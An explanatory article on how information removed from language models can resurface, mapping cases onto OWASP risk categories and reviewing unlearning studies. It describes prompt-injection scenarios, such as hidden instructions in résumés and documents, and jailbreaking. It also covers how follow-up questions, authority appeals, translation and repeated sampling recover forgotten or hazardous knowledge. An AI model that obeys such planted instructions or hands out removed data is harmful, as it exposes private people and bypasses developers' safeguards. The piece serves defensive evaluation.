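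Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, makes the more modest point that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incidents measure what has caused harm. Patel accepts the defence explanation, but the distinction doesn't depend on it. Injection's first place reflects concern among specialists and is not evidence that injection causes most leaks, let alone most cases in which removed information comes back.

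Infosecurity Magazine reports that perception and evidence correspond closely for disclosure. Invicti's article calls disclosure the only entry on which the two fully agree, but also says they agree most clearly on excessive agency, the risk of giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. In a September press release from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity also names excessive agency as the clearest agreement. Disclosure's second place is well supported either way. But its rank can't show how common resurfacing is, because the category includes data that nobody tried to remove.

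### A means and an outcome

Prompt injection is a way of changing what a model does, whereas disclosure is a result, in which information reaches someone or somewhere it shouldn't. OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection lists disclosure as one possible consequence, along with biased output, unauthorised use of connected tools and manipulated decisions.

Either risk can therefore occur without the other. In one of OWASP's injection scenarios, a job applicant hides instructions in a résumé, and a model helping the employer recommends the applicant regardless of what the résumé contains. No confidential information leaks. In one of its disclosure scenarios, a user receives someone else's personal data without any injection, because the application did not clean its data properly. A version in the 2023 edition specifies that the user is legitimate and behaves in a "non-malicious manner".

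The two risks can also occur together, as when hidden text on a web page leads a model to send a private conversation to an outsider. An engineer who classifies such an incident only as prompt injection may fix how the application handles web pages without asking why the conversation was available to send. If the engineer treats it only as disclosure, they may delete one record and leave the application open to further hidden instructions.

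Resurfacing, in contrast, describes the history of the information, so it is neither a means nor an outcome in OWASP's sense. For each case, we therefore need to ask separately whether some input changed the model's behaviour and whether sensitive information reached an unauthorised channel.

### Broad and narrow definitions of injection

OWASP defines prompt injection broadly. In its 2025 entry, it divides injection into direct injection, which a user types, and indirect injection, which arrives in outside material such as a website or file, and says that both kinds can be unintentional. In its example of an accident, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to detect AI-written applications. An applicant unaware of the instruction asks a model to improve a résumé for the job and triggers the detection.

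Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, uses the term more narrowly, for attacks that mix untrusted text with a developer's trusted instructions. Applications are vulnerable because the model receives both as one stream of tokens and may follow the untrusted text. By this definition, a person who simply asks a chatbot a question and gets an answer the developer would have preferred to withhold has not used prompt injection.

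Whether a piece of text is an injection can depend on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. If the user asks for a summary, the instruction is just text to summarise, and an agent that obeys it has made a mistake, but if the user asks the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it is a legitimate command. The study covers indirect injection, not instructions that users give directly.

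Sources also disagree about whether jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules, is a kind of prompt injection. OWASP's 2023 edition used the term as another name for direct injection, and the 2025 entry calls jailbreaking a form of injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as distinct techniques, although each can aid the other. The difference affects developers who remove information by training a model to refuse requests for it. If a user gets the model to answer anyway, OWASP would class that as injection, but under IBM's distinction an engineer could call it only jailbreaking.

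The hardest question is how broadly to read OWASP's definition of prompt injection. In the 2025 entry, injection occurs when prompts alter a model's "behavior or output in unintended ways". A developer who removed Holt's postcode did not intend the model to output it. Read literally, the definition would therefore count any question that brought the postcode back as an injection.

That reading is too broad. Developers don't intend false answers either, so every question that produced one would also be an injection, and OWASP wouldn't need its separate entry on misinformation. It makes more sense to ask whether the input changed how the model behaves. A chatbot that answers a question about a choir is behaving normally, even if the answer contains data it should no longer have. The 2026 definition, as both Infosecurity Magazine and Respan give it, fits this test better because it leaves out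 "output" and refers only to the model's behaviour.

### Six cases

The table applies these definitions to six ways Holt's postcode, or a trace of it, might resurface. In each case, the developer believed it had removed the postcode, and the user is someone other than Holt. OWASP has not ruled on these cases, so the classifications are interpretations of its wording.

| What happens | Injection under OWASP's definition? | Injection under the narrow definition? | Disclosure? |
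|---|---|---|---|
| A plain question returns the postcode | Probably not | No | Yes |
| The model withholds it, the user asks "are you sure?", and the model states it | Disputable | Usually not | Yes |
| The user supplies the postcode and the model repeats it | No | No | Usually not |
| The model infers it from other details | Usually not | No | Disputable |
| A hidden instruction in a document makes the application fetch an old copy | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the copy reaches someone with no right to it |
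| A refusal reveals that something was removed | No | No | Disputable |

A plain question that returns the postcode is the clearest example of disclosure without injection. The postcode can count as sensitive even though the choir had published it on its contact page, because the 2026 definition covers regulated data as well as confidential data, and data-protection law can apply to personal details that were once public. OWASP's scenarios show that disclosure still counts when the user asks innocently.

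The classification would be less certain for other kinds of removed material. An engineer could reasonably file a passage from a bestselling novel under disclosure because the 2025 entry mentions breaches of intellectual property, even though the passage is not confidential. Hazardous knowledge that a model learned from published articles fits poorly under disclosure, since it may be neither private nor secret. If a user gets past the model's safeguards to obtain it, OWASP's injection entry is the better match, because it covers jailbreaking and lists harmful content among the effects.

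Whether "are you sure?" counts as prompt injection depends largely on what the model was doing beforehand. If the developer had trained it to refuse questions about Holt's address, the follow-up has moved it away from behaviour the developer chose. This can count as direct injection under OWASP's broad definition, even if the user was only checking. The case for injection is much weaker if the model had given a wrong postcode and corrected it when asked, because developers generally want a chatbot to reconsider its answers on request.

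The narrow definition usually excludes both versions, because the user is making their own request and has not inserted outside text into someone else's. An arguable exception is when the model had a hidden instruction to withhold the postcode, since the user's message might then count as untrusted text that overrode a trusted instruction. An engineer would probably need to know whether the user was trying to get around the instruction, which is rarely clear from a single short question.

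When a neighbour pastes an old choir newsletter into a chatbot and it repeats the postcode, the neighbour learns nothing new. No stored data has leaked, and the developer may be right that the model no longer holds the postcode. But disclosure can still occur if the application saves the newsletter, or a note about it, and later shows the postcode to another user who didn't have it. OWASP's 2025 entry warns about this sequence, in which people provide sensitive data without realising that it may appear in a later reply.

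Inference is harder to classify. Suppose the user mentions the village and describes the street, and the model works out the right postcode from its general knowledge. For Holt the effect is the same as a leak, because a stranger can now find the house, but an engineer would find no source for it. The 2025 entry mentions attackers who reconstruct a model's inputs, so OWASP does not restrict disclosure to word-for-word copying. However, reconstructing training data is different from deducing a fact that any well-informed person could work out.

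Disclosure is a fair description if the system contributed something confidential, such as a clue from the charity's private files, because the application has then exposed part of what it was supposed to protect. If every clue came from the user or from public knowledge, Holt may have a privacy complaint, but OWASP's wording fits poorly. If the model guesses wrong and states the result with confidence, the problem belongs under misinformation.

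The hidden instruction is the only case in which both entries clearly apply. A charity employee might ask the chatbot to summarise a new application that contains a hidden instruction to look up Holt's old one as well. The employee didn't ask for this, so it is injection under both definitions. Whether it is also disclosure depends on who sees the result. An outsider clearly has no right to the old postcode. An employee might have permission to read every grant application, but Holt could object that nobody should read this one, since the charity had agreed to delete it. OWASP's phrase "unauthorized channel" doesn't make clear whether the employee's permission or the charity's agreement takes priority.

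Excessive agency may apply here too. A chatbot that only needs to summarise one document has no obvious reason to be able to search all the others, and the instruction would have achieved little without that ability.

Finally, a chatbot might answer that it can't share details that Maren Holt asked the company to delete. The postcode stays hidden, but the reply confirms that Holt made a request. This hardly matters for a postcode, but with a medical record or a criminal accusation, the most sensitive fact may be that there was something to remove, and a refusal that confirms it would be a disclosure on any reasonable reading. A refusal that sounds the same whether or not there was anything to remove would avoid the problem.

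### Hidden context exposure and vector weaknesses

Two lower-ranked entries sometimes describe a case better. The 2025 edition introduced system prompt leakage in seventh place, for applications that reveal the developer's hidden instructions. In 2026 OWASP renamed it hidden context exposure, moved it to eighth and widened it. According to SecureFlag's security knowledge base, the entry now covers instructions, retrieved policy text, tool descriptions and any other rules that the application puts into the context window without showing them to the user. It applies whether an attacker extracts, infers or reconstructs this material.

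Developers create this kind of hidden text when they use an instruction to suppress information. If the charity's chatbot reads an instruction never to mention that Holt lives at QX4 7ZJ, anyone who gets the model to repeat the instruction also gets the postcode. The exposed instruction falls under hidden context exposure, and the postcode falls under sensitive information disclosure. Invicti likewise counts passwords in the context window as disclosures in their own right.

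The wider 2026 scope matters for the design that Ren and colleagues describe, in which an application recognises a question about forgotten data and adds a confidentiality instruction. That instruction might not be part of the fixed system prompt, so it fitted poorly under the old title but clearly fits the new one. A refusal also fits here if it lets someone work out which names are on the application's list. But if the refusal comes from the model's training, there is no hidden text to expose, and sensitive information disclosure is the closer category.

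Vector and embedding weaknesses, ranked eighth in 2025 and ninth in 2026, concern retrieval systems that pick the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. According to Respan, the 2026 entry includes searches that return another customer's documents from a shared store or ignore access rules, and embedding inversion, which means recovering the original text from the stored numbers. Many of these failures differ from injection because they need no instruction in the retrieved text.

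In Holt's case, the entry would apply if several charities shared an index and a search by one of them returned the grant application from another. It would also apply if the charity deleted the application's text but kept its embedding, and someone reconstructed the postcode from it. The entry would fit poorly if the charity simply forgot to delete the application and its own chatbot found it, because the search would have worked as designed and the incomplete deletion would have led to an ordinary disclosure.

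### What the guidance covers about removal

OWASP's 2025 disclosure entry doesn't mention unlearning. Its closest advice is to keep clear policies for retaining, using and deleting data. Most of its other measures aim to keep sensitive data out of training, restrict access to it or filter it. These precautions are sensible for data an application still holds openly, but they don't help a developer tell whether an attempt to remove something from a trained model has worked.

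The summaries of the 2026 entry by Respan and Infosecurity Magazine do not mention unlearning either, although summaries can omit details. TechFeed, a Japanese technology-news service, lists memorised training data under the 2026 disclosure entry, and OWASP had already named memorisation as a cause of disclosure in 2023. Recovering supposedly forgotten data from a model's weights therefore counts as a leak under OWASP's list, even where the guidance does not treat the failed removal as a separate category.

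An incident record should include the OWASP heading, but also what somebody had tried to remove, from where, and which copy reached the reply. If the charity's chatbot gives out Holt's postcode, the heading is sensitive information disclosure whether the postcode came from the model's weights, where the developer has to act, or from the charity's index, where the charity does.

The OWASP Top 10 concentrates on how applications fail, while a separate OWASP guide is organised around data. *GenAI Data Security Risks & Mitigations 2026*, published in March (OWASP, 2026), covers the data in an AI system from training and fine-tuning sets to users' prompts and the model's outputs. This includes both the contact page from which a model learned the postcode and the reply in which it reappears. Invicti reports that an appendix to the 2026 edition of the Top 10 links each of the ten risks to this guide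 and to eight other frameworks, so an engineer who starts from a disclosure can look up the related data risks.

OWASP has a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which it announced in December 2025. Respan explains that this list applies when a model uses tools, keeps memories between sessions and acts on other systems, while the Top 10 for LLM Applications covers a model as one component of an application. Many incidents lie on the boundary between the two lists, and OWASP recommends reading both. A chatbot that saves Holt's postcode as a memory and later enters it in a delivery form would be a boundary case.

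## Recovering removed information through conversation

A chatbot user can only choose what to ask, how to word it and what to say next, and cannot inspect the model's probabilities as Hu and colleagues did. These choices still matter because developers carry out approximate unlearning on particular examples, and the effect may not extend to other ways of asking for the same fact. For example, a model trained to decline direct questions about Maren Holt's postcode may still reveal it when asked to fill in a form.

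### Forgetting depends on the form of the question

The fact that the novelist Stephen King was born in 1947 can be tested with a question, a sentence with a missing word or a multiple-choice test. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tests facts about 200 well-known people in several such forms. It measures how much each unlearning method lowered the probability of the right answer relative to the original model. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

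| Form of question | Training to refuse | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimisation (NPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 58% lower | 42% lower | 47% lower |
| Fill in the blank | 34% lower | 49% lower | 53% lower |
| Multiple choice | 6% lower | 20% lower | 20% lower |

Refusal training used question-and-answer pairs and worked best on questions that resembled them. For direct questions about people the model was meant to remember, it also lowered the probability of correct answers by 48%. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore a general tendency not to answer short questions.

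Gradient ascent and NPO trained the model on ordinary text, so their effect on direct questions carried over to fill-in-the-blank questions. After training on text about King, the model is less likely to produce "1947". But in a multiple-choice test it has to produce "A", and the training did not make "A" less likely. To choose the right letter, the model must still connect King with 1947.

Multiple choice is an easier test, though, because the model only has to recognise the right answer among the options. Someone could only get Holt's postcode this way if they already had a few candidates that included it.

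The language of the question can matter too. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, used questions about the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, translated into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese. The Hindi and Chinese questions also came in Latin letters. A model passed if a statistical test could not distinguish its answers from those of a model trained without the facts. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters. It failed when the same Hindi words were in Hindi's own script, so the writing system alone changed the result.

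Poor translation is an unlikely explanation. Fluent reviewers checked 400 examples in each version and approved 96.5% of those in Hindi script, slightly more than those in Latin letters. Lizzo and Heck also found that the model stored the facts partly in a form shared by all the languages and partly in language-specific forms. Removing the shared part caused forgetting across languages, whereas removing a language-specific part mainly affected that language. They tested one unlearning method this way, chosen because it was the only one of seven to pass even in English.

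A user can also ask about a fact indirectly, for example by asking for the continent of a person's country of citizenship instead of the country. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, on six kinds of question that need more than one step of reasoning. It measured forgetting as the share of the original model's accuracy that unlearning removed. In the smallest model, the unlearning method NPO removed 72% of that accuracy on direct questions, 61% on questions that chained two facts, and 27% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a consequence.

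The larger models were not reliably better. In the 32-billion-weight model, NPO reduced accuracy by 59% on direct questions but only 16% on questions answerable by ruling out alternatives. Indirect questions don't always reveal more, however. In the smallest model, gradient ascent reduced accuracy more on chained and backward questions than on direct ones. A developer who tests only direct questions therefore can't predict whether the model will do better or worse on the others.

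### Questioning the first answer

All these tests use a single question. In a conversation, the user can also respond to the answer, and Pan and Wang (2026) studied this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*. They tested two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-Beta, with three families of unlearning methods: gradient ascent, NPO and representation misdirection (RMU), which scrambles the model's intermediate results. They ran gradient ascent and NPO alone and with each of two retain terms, so each model had seven unlearned versions. The unlearned material was expert knowledge from the WMDP benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%.

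Pan and Wang simulated two kinds of follow-up. In the first, the user told the model that its answer was wrong, but only when it was. In the second, the user asked the model to reconsider without hinting at whether it had been right. These are the scores for four versions of Llama on the biology questions.

| Version of Llama | First answer | After learning that wrong answers are wrong | After a request to reconsider |
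|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.93% | 83.03% | 65.51% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.98% | 59.23% | 41.48% |
| NPO | 24.90% | 69.68% | 47.76% |
| RMU | 26.87% | 31.89% | 26.79% |

The NPO version seems to have forgotten the subject completely, until the user says that its wrong answers are wrong and its score rises to 69.68%. But the user has given it a great deal of help. The model keeps the 24.90% it got right, and for the other 75.10% it now knows that one option is wrong. If it guesses among the remaining three, it will get a third of those right:

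24.90% + 75.10% ÷ 3 ≈ 49.9%

So the right comparison is with about 50%, not 25%, and the model beat chance by about 20 percentage points.

The second follow-up, the request to reconsider, gives no such help, so it provides cleaner evidence. A model that knew nothing would still score about 25% on average, even if it changed every answer, but this one reached 47.76%. It changed only 26% of its answers and its score rose by almost 23 points, so at least 88% of the changes must have been from a wrong answer to the right one. Replacing wrong answers at random would produce the right one only a third of the time. The original Llama did slightly worse after reconsidering, so the request doesn't make models more accurate in general.

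The effect varied a lot between models and subjects. On the biology questions, the six Llama versions that used gradient ascent or NPO scored between 41% and 53% after reconsidering, while the corresponding Zephyr versions scored only 25% to 37%. On the cybersecurity questions, no version of either model that used these methods scored above 35% after reconsidering. The original Llama scored only about 41% on those questions, so there was less to recover.

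### How much the models had forgotten to begin with

Pan and Wang conclude that single-question tests can overestimate forgetting. Based on their figures, one reason may be that gradient ascent and NPO damaged much more than the forgotten subject. The original models scored 55% to 57% on a general-knowledge test in the same format. All twelve versions that had unlearned biology by these methods scored between 23% and 30%, so they were close to guessing on all subjects.

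Some of the models may have all given the same letter every time instead of guessing. On the cybersecurity questions, five of the six Zephyr versions initially scored exactly 26.57%, which would be a remarkable coincidence if they had guessed separately. A follow-up that broke this pattern would let information the model still held affect its answers again.

The knowledge was still in the model, so this counts as recovery whatever the mechanism. It is less clear whether the same follow-ups would work on a model that had lost one subject but could still answer other questions normally.

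### Earlier conversation on another subject

Pan and Wang also tested whether information can return without anyone questioning an answer. Before the test question, the model answered five others, and the simulated user confirmed right answers and corrected wrong ones. The earlier questions were about either the forgotten subject or sociology, and were either multiple-choice or open-ended. The table shows results for two of the unlearned models on the biology questions.

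| Preceding dialogue | Llama after NPO | Zephyr after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.29% | 25.14% |
| Forgotten subject, multiple choice | 31.26% | 33.62% |
| Forgotten subject, open questions | 31.03% | 24.67% |
| Sociology, multiple choice | 31.81% | 31.34% |
| Sociology, open questions | 29.38% | 25.53% |

A conversation about sociology helped Llama answer questions on the forgotten subject about as much as a conversation on that subject did. Zephyr improved only when the earlier questions were multiple-choice. When the earlier questions concern the forgotten subject, the user's corrections might supply useful facts, so some of the information may have been reintroduced rather than recovered. Sociology answers can't supply the facts needed for a biology question, so the knowledge must have come from the model's weights.

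These gains are small compared with the original models' scores of 62% and 67%, and they weren't specific to the forgotten subject. After the multiple-choice sociology dialogue, the Llama version in the table also improved on the general-knowledge test, from 27.70% to 35.77%. The dialogue seems to have restored some of the model's general ability to answer such questions, along with some of the forgotten knowledge.

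### Resistance and unresponsiveness

RMU held up much better against both kinds of follow-up, but partly because the model became less responsive to them. When the user said an answer was wrong, the original Llama changed it 99.8% of the time, compared with only 17.6% for the RMU version. Pan and Wang call this behavior "rigidity" and doubt that RMU removed the knowledge.

One of their variations helps to separate a model's tendency to repeat its answer from a lack of knowledge. They repeated the first follow-up but prevented the model from choosing its first answer again, leaving three options. The NPO version of Llama then corrected 60% of its earlier mistakes. The RMU version corrected 37%, against 33% for guessing, so it had little usable knowledge even when it had to change its answer. The tendency to repeat answers partly explains the RMU version's resistance, but it is probably not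 the main reason.

RMU has another drawback in conversation. It left Llama's general-knowledge score almost intact, at 55%, but the score fell to 23% after five questions about the forgotten subject. A user who brought up that subject early on could get unreliable answers about everything else. Pan and Wang found a similar trade-off when they strengthened gradient ascent and NPO by taking larger training steps. The models recovered less of the removed information, but they also stopped revising their answers.

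When a chatbot refuses questions about one subject in a distinctive way, a user can tell what the developer removed, even if the answer stays hidden. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) found this in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*.

### Rewording and answer formats

Other evidence is more favourable to unlearning. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight methods on three families of models, using the same biology benchmark as Pan and Wang. They changed the style, vocabulary or language of the questions, or added irrelevant text. Seven of the eight methods withstood these changes. With the eighth, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), one kind of irrelevant text raised a model's score from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% before unlearning.

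The team also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the right answer from each model's intermediate results. The probes failed on the RMU model, with or without the irrelevant text. On the ELM model they began to work once the irrelevant text was added, so ELM had apparently made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it.

Of the seven methods that held up, RMU and two others also left the model's general ability roughly unchanged. The other four reduced it, so they may be robust partly because they made the model worse at everything.

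Jang and colleagues think that answer formatting explains many of the recoveries that earlier researchers reported. On a multiple-choice test with four options, an unlearned model with no knowledge of a subject might give a valid letter only 40% of the time and otherwise produce refusals or nonsense. If the test marks those replies as wrong, the model will score 10%. A rewording that gets it to give a letter every time will raise the score to 25%, which looks like recovery although no knowledge has come back. The RMU model did give a valid letter only about 40% of the time. Jang and colleagues therefore gave unreadable answers the score expected from guessing, and they also checked which of the four letters the model assigned the highest probability.

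Pan and Wang always took the model's most likely letter as its answer too, so unreadable answers cannot explain their results. A model also needs some real knowledge to score well above chance, such as the 47.76% after a neutral request. But taking the most likely letter doesn't correct for a model that tends to choose the same letter whatever the question.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found RMU robust, and Jang and colleagues didn't test NPO. The clearest disagreement is over gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained text, which withstood rewording in one study but not follow-up questions in the other. The teams used different unlearned models, which may explain the difference. Asking a model to revisit an answer may also have an effect that rewording the first question does not.

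### Persuasion and links between facts

When people ask a question, they may explain why they need to know or mention their job. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) compares plain questions with versions that appeal to emotion, reasoning or authority. The questions are about either the Harry Potter books or US senators between 2000 and 2010. The study uses four models, with 2.7 to 13 billion weights, and two unlearning methods. One method trains the model to continue text about the subject in a generic way, and the other is gradient ascent with a retain term that tracks the original model's predictions.

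Appeals to authority produced more correct answers than plain questions in 14 of the 16 combinations of subject, method and model. With gradient ascent, the gain on Harry Potter was about 16 percentage points for every model. The largest gain was in the 13-billion-weight model after generic retraining, where correct answers about senators rose from 30.3% to 48.7%. That model had barely forgotten the senators, as its average score across all the wordings had dropped only from 55.5% to 50.6%.

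Shah and colleagues also wanted to know which facts leak. They drew a network for each subject, in which characters or politicians are linked if they appear together in the source texts. They then scored each question by the names in it:

score = sum over names of (number of mentions × 0.85<sup>*h*</sup>)

Here *h* is the number of links between that name and the nearest central figure. A question that mentions Harry Potter and a minor character two links away, once each, scores 1 + 0.85² ≈ 1.72. A high score means the question concerns a well-connected part of the subject.

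Before unlearning, the models were more often correct on questions about well-connected facts, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Generic retraining lowered the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33, so the best-connected facts were still the most likely to leak. Gradient ascent reversed the relationship, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.25. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share many weights, so each step of gradient ascent against one fact also damages the others.

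To test whether the links were the cause, the researchers rewrote questions to mention more or fewer connected names while still asking for the same fact. After generic retraining, raising the scores of poorly connected questions increased the rate of correct answers from 11% to 69%. After gradient ascent, the same kind of change lowered it from 13% to 4%. Both changes went in the direction the correlations suggested, but the first is surprisingly large, since even a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the answers. The added names may also have worked as ordinary clues, which would be closer to reintroducing the information than recovering it.

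Their explanation also fits poorly with the results on authority. Questions that appealed to authority had the highest connection scores, so after gradient ascent they should have produced fewer correct answers than plain questions. Instead, they produced more for all four models and both subjects. The framing must therefore have an effect that the score doesn't capture. Shah and colleagues do find that framing has its own effects, but when they hold the score fixed, they estimate a slight decrease for authority.

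The network is still useful for prediction. A predictive model that used the network, the unlearning method, the language model's size, the subject and the framing ranked a question that would get a correct answer above one that wouldn't about 83% of the time. A developer could make such a forecast before unlearning anything, but it was only partly reliable for a subject the predictive model had not been fitted to.

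### Asking the same question many times

Repeating the same question can also recover forgotten information, because chatbots usually pick tokens with some randomness. Most tests of unlearning instead take the most probable token at every step, so the same question always gets the same reply. If the model gives a forgotten answer a small probability, a single test will probably miss it, but it may appear when many people ask or when one person keeps regenerating the reply.

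If each reply has an independent 2% chance of containing Holt's postcode, the chance that none of 50 replies contains it is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 64%. In general, for a probability *p* per reply and *k* replies, it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this idea into a measure. They generate several replies to a question and score each from 0 to 1 by how much of the forgotten answer it contains. Leak@k is the expected value of the highest score among *k* replies:

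leak@k = E[max(*S*<sub>1</sub>, …, *S*<sub>k</sub>)]

If each score is 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, this equals the probability of at least one leak. The team generated 200 replies to each question and averaged over every selection of *k* replies, which gives a steadier estimate than a single batch of *k*.

The main test used the invented authors from TOFU and a small Llama model with about one billion weights. The table shows the average percentage chance of at least one correct reply when the model samples freely from its probabilities.

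| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE, the team's own method | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The NPO model reached 74.5%, but the retrained model reached 62.2% without ever learning the facts, so much of the increase must come from lucky guesses. In another test, on news articles, one question was about the new number of a Polish bus route, formerly the 666. The retrained model, which wasn't trained on the article, still correctly answered 669 in one of its 64 replies.

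The gap between NPO and the retrained model is a fairer measure of what NPO left behind. It grows from under 4 points for one reply to over 12 for 128, so repeated sampling exposes leftover information that would mostly not show up in a single reply. The two methods at the bottom of the table give the right answer less often than a model that never saw it. This helps keep the answer out of replies, but by the retraining standard it is a sign of suppression.

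The simple formula applies to one question at a time, so using it on these averages would be misleading. If every answer had a 20.6% chance of leaking per reply, the NPO model would leak 84% of the answers within eight replies, but the measured figure is 47.6%. Some answers leak often and others hardly ever, so more replies mostly repeat the same leaks.

Leak@k also counts a success even if only one of 128 replies is right. A user who doesn't know the answer may have no way to tell which reply that is. The measure therefore tests whether the information can appear, and a separate test would be needed to find out whether anyone could recognise it.

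### Private facts and general knowledge

None of these experiments used anyone's real private details. The closest are the tests on invented authors, whose biographies resemble personal data.

| Studies | What the models had to forget |
|---|---|
| Lizzo and Heck; Reisizadeh and colleagues, main test | Biographies of invented people |
| Ye and colleagues | Public facts about real people |
| Shah and colleagues | Harry Potter and the public record of US senators |
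| Qian and colleagues | General facts and Harry Potter |
| Pan and Wang; Jang and colleagues | Expert knowledge |

In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on public facts about real people from Wikipedia and Wikidata. They asked about each person indirectly, often without using the person's name. The original Llama model revealed the target in 63.89% of these tests. After four existing unlearning methods, the rate ranged from 54% to 75%, so none had much effect on what indirect questions could recover. One of the four had seemed very successful on ordinary questions, where the model named the person only 1.5% of the time. The team's own method reduced recovery to 20.15%, and most of the remaining cases came from harder tests, such as those using several turns or other languages.

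Hu and colleagues give a reason to expect private details to be harder to recover than general knowledge. General knowledge is interconnected, so a model that has lost one fact can often work it out from others, but a private detail usually has no such connections. For example, nobody can deduce a person's insurance number from someone else's, or from a date of birth. Indirect questions and names linked to many other facts should therefore help less in recovering a postcode than the plot of a novel, unless the user supplies clues that narrow it down.

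However, a postcode is still subject to the other weaknesses. A model may withhold it when asked one way and give it when asked another, or give it in only one of many replies. Guessing is also a much less plausible explanation when a private detail appears. The pattern of QX4 7ZJ allows about 46 million combinations of letters and digits. If a model guessed among them at random, the chance of hitting Holt's postcode in 128 replies would be less than one in 350,000. A model that knew which codes belong to her area would have better odds, but a correct full postcode in even one reply would be strong evidence that it came from the model's weights, provided that nothing in the context window had supplied it.

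## Supplying or inferring removed information from context

Even after perfect unlearning, a conversation can reintroduce removed information by supplying it or giving the model enough clues to work it out. How much this matters depends on what the developer removed, because a model can rebuild some kinds of information from its remaining knowledge far more easily than others.

### The ununlearning argument

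Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that unlearning alone cannot make a model unable to do something its developer wants to prevent, such as help with weapons development. They illustrate this with an imagined model that has six simple pieces of knowledge, which they call axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. The model combines these into three larger ideas, or theorems.

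| Idea | Definition |
|---|---|
| Cat | Has ears, eyes and a tail |
| Tiger | Is a cat, and is big and striped |
| Zebra | Is big and striped, and gallops |

Suppose a developer forbids any reasoning about tigers and completely removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still knows what a cat is and what "big" and "striped" mean, so a user can explain in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could also remove "big" and "striped", but then the model would no longer understand zebras, which it is supposed to keep knowing about.

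Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning" and write it as

*M*(*X̂*) ≈ *M̂*(prompt + *X̂*)

where *M* is the original model, *M̂* is the unlearned one and *X̂* is the removed knowledge. With the right prompt, the unlearned model responds on the removed subject roughly as the original did without the prompt.

The argument applies even to exact unlearning. At best, an unlearning method produces a model that never saw anything about tigers, and a prompt can still teach that model what a tiger is. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They consider training the model to treat a subject as forbidden, but the developer would have to foresee every harmful use, and a malicious user can learn from a refusal which requests are worth pursuing.

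The paper reports no experiments, so the strength of its argument depends on its assumptions. It is hard to dispute that the parts of an idea remain in the model if other tasks require them. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of school chemistry, which a model should be able to explain even if its developer doesn't want it to help make explosives.

The assumption about the prompt is weaker. Someone who can define a tiger as a big, striped cat already knows what a tiger is, and gains only what the model can deduce from the definition. A model that knows cats hunt can conclude that tigers probably hunt, but not that wild tigers live in Asia, because nothing about size, stripes or cats implies that. The formula therefore holds for conclusions that follow from the definition and the model's remaining knowledge, while any other fact about tigers returns only if the user types it in. For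 a dangerous skill, the risk depends on how much of it follows from general science that the developer wants to keep in the model.

The model must also reason well enough to combine the parts. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that a model cannot always perform a task perfectly from a description alone.

The unlearning may still have met the retraining standard, which concerns only the influence of the training data. But the developer in the example wanted a model that could not reason about tigers at all.

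### Random numbers and postcodes

Shumailov and colleagues explicitly exclude removal for privacy from their argument. This makes sense for a detail such as a random insurance number, which has no simpler parts for the model to keep. The only way to reintroduce it is to put the number itself in the context window. The formula then holds trivially, but a user who typed the number has learned nothing.

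Holt's postcode is easier to infer because postcodes follow geography. Suppose maps available to the model show that every postcode in her village begins QX4 7. Then only the last two letters are missing, which leaves 26 × 26 = 676 possibilities, and the street name may reduce those to one.

The model can do this without having memorized anything about Holt. The user supplies the connection between her and the street, and the rest comes from the map. Removing every document about Holt would not prevent this, and removing the map would make the chatbot useless for anyone who needs a postcode in that village.

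### Facts that follow from other facts

Many facts that people want removed are connected to others in this way. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, measured how far related facts can reveal a removed one. In one of their examples, a model might no longer output that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but still output that it has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, from which a user could infer the removed fact.

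The team took facts from YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million statements drawn largely from Wikipedia. Each statement links two things by a relation, such as a company owning a building. The researchers chose 200 facts that Llama 3 8B already knew and 200 that Qwen2.5 7B did, and removed them with five methods, including gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO). They presented the facts as either sentences or questions, and trained either the whole model or a small set of added weights. Across the two models, this made 40 combinations.

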